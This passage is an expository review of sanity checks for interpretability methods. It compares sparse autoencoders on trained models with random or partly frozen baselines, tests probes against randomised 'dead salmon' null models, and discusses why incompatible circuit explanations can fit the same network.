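Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks and found signs that these networks may even make the activations sparser. They leave open whether preserving or adding such structure matters more in language models. Either way, the effect resembles how Guided Backpropagation recovers a photograph; random filters pass on the input's structure there too.

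Heap and colleagues themselves raise a fair objection. A random network does carry the identity of each word forward, so an autoencoder that finds a "trainers" feature may be describing the network correctly. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about heatmaps of a single digit. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against using the score as a sign of learning than against the autoencoders.

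Heap and colleagues describe two earlier studies that did find a clear difference between trained and random networks. Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with a trained transformer than with a random one. Bricken and others found that automated scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because a rare word such as "serendipitous" already marks a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. Perhaps more importantly, a single move reveals little about the position on the board, so a network has to combine many moves to represent a fork, and random weights are unlikely to do that. In ordinary text, a network can match a description such as "mentions of trainers" without combining words. The one-layer result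 fits the lower scores of the smallest random Pythia models, but nobody has explained why the gap should shrink with size.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised part of the autoencoder. They worked mainly with one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and a dictionary of 73,728 features. They compared normal autoencoders with three restricted ones:

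- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns when to use each of them.
- A soft-frozen decoder may adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so what each feature responds to is largely fixed in advance, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for one popular design, BatchTopK, averaged over three runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a positive review. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model output that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

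| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability, measured by the accuracy of automated descriptions, was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.87 for the best restricted one. (The paper's main text gives 0.88.) Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders.

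Saying that the baselines "match" the trained autoencoders overstates the result. The headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline is best on all of them. The paper's significance tests, across three layers of two language models, favour the trained autoencoders in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Automated descriptions depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder learns freely in both versions with a restricted decoder, including the one that scored 0.87 for interpretability. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. A soft-frozen direction can also learn a lot. It may consist of 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a new one. A similarity of 0.6 to the new direction is large in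 a layer with 2,304 units, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The frozen encoder's probing result is harder to dismiss. It scored 0.64, retaining more than 60 per cent of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept by chance.

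The editing score has a different weakness. It averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect scores 0 on the first, 1 on the second, and 0.5 overall. On Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, one broken baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, yet scored 0.485 for editing. The trained autoencoder scored 0.527. Both scores are close to 0.5, so they give almost no information about either the baseline or the autoencoder.

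Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same autoencoder through these benchmarks five times with different random seeds. For probing with one feature, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although those scores are averages of three runs. On two other benchmarks, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. A small gap between trained and random autoencoders may therefore be due as much to flaws in the benchmark as to flaws in the trained autoencoder.

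### Artificial activations with known features

To get around this, Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, then looked for the learned direction closest to each true one. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43 per cent.

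The low figures are partly due to the set-up. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features, and the most common 9 per cent produce nearly 60 per cent of all activity at the frequencies used here. The rarest features occur about three times in a million samples.

The simpler version of the experiment, in which all features were equally common, is more damaging. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, which shows that they could be recovered from the data. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), yet they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. A design can therefore reconstruct the data well with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its restricted versions again came close to the trained one.

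Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and completely random autoencoders on CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, by viewing the pictures that activated each feature. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones. In the other two, many trained features remained ambiguous. They judged the features by eye and examined only rarely active ones, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

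### A dead salmon and a general test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with positive or negative reviews. Several correlations were nominally significant.

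This mistake is easy to fix. Among 100 unrelated patterns, about five will pass a 5 per cent significance test by luck, and a standard correction removes them. A more troublesome result is that the researchers' probe was more accurate than guessing even on the random BERT. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, much like the classifier behind a concept direction.

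They propose comparing every explanation with a null model, a system known to lack the learned mechanism. The analyst runs the same method on B randomised networks and counts how many of them score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised networks reaches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The method can be a probe, an autoencoder or a procedure for finding circuits, as long as it produces a score.

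The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each:

| Property the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer clearly better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia) | Clearly better even before the first layer | The final layers better |

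So some probes do pass. In the third test, the randomised networks kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison measures only what the trained layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers ended clearly above that.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. A word like "awful" reveals the sentiment, and even a random network preserves information about the word. The researchers make the same point about parts of speech, and suggest testing properties that a simple classifier cannot read from the words themselves. The chess result also supports this.

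A null model also has to fit the claim. Random weights test whether training mattered, re-initialising one block tests whether that block mattered, and shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would find something in any data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests the claim that a direction in a model's activations carries a particular cue by comparing it with two others, a random direction with the same statistics as real activations and a direction fitted the same way as the real one but to shuffled labels. The shuffled-label comparison was stricter and separated real effects from artefacts of the fitting procedure. Using only the random direction could have let some of those artefacts pass as real effects.

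### Why several explanations can fit

Circuits have failed such tests as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an exhaustive study of toy networks in which Méloux and others found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. It also cites a proof by Sutter and others that methods for matching a network to a simpler algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks.

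Null models cannot solve all of this, because two incompatible explanations may both beat the null. The paper illustrates the problem with a network so small that everything about it is known. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the analyst sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the outputs stay the same:

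| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (A and B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, "only A" and "only B" both reproduce the network's output perfectly. One analyst could report that A computes the answer and another that B does, and more data of the same kind would never settle the question, which statisticians call non-identifiable. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle it either, because the two are the same size. Forcing one unit at a time does, because only the circuit with both units then gives the right output every time. Without that test, the evidence shows only that either unit suffices.

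Knowing which units to force is much harder in a large network, because a backup pathway may take over only in some contexts. In experiments the paper describes, removing an apparently important component left the behaviour unchanged because other components compensated.

Features have a related problem. The artificial data showed that many dictionaries can fit the same activations, just as many lists of pixel scores can fit one output. The paper recommends that researchers restrict what counts as an acceptable explanation for features, for example by limiting its complexity, and that they intervene on the network in more ways for circuits.

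Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that better methods will eventually find it. The paper argues that even if this is true, the evidence has to single out that algorithm, and in the small network it does not.

The paper goes further and calls non-identifiability the common cause of these failures. That explanation fits circuits well, but not the sentiment probe or the features for single words. In those cases the methods may have described the random networks correctly, and the mistake was to treat a high score as evidence of learning. The paper lists this kind of mismatch as a separate problem, and comparison with a suitable null model can expose it without identifying a unique explanation.
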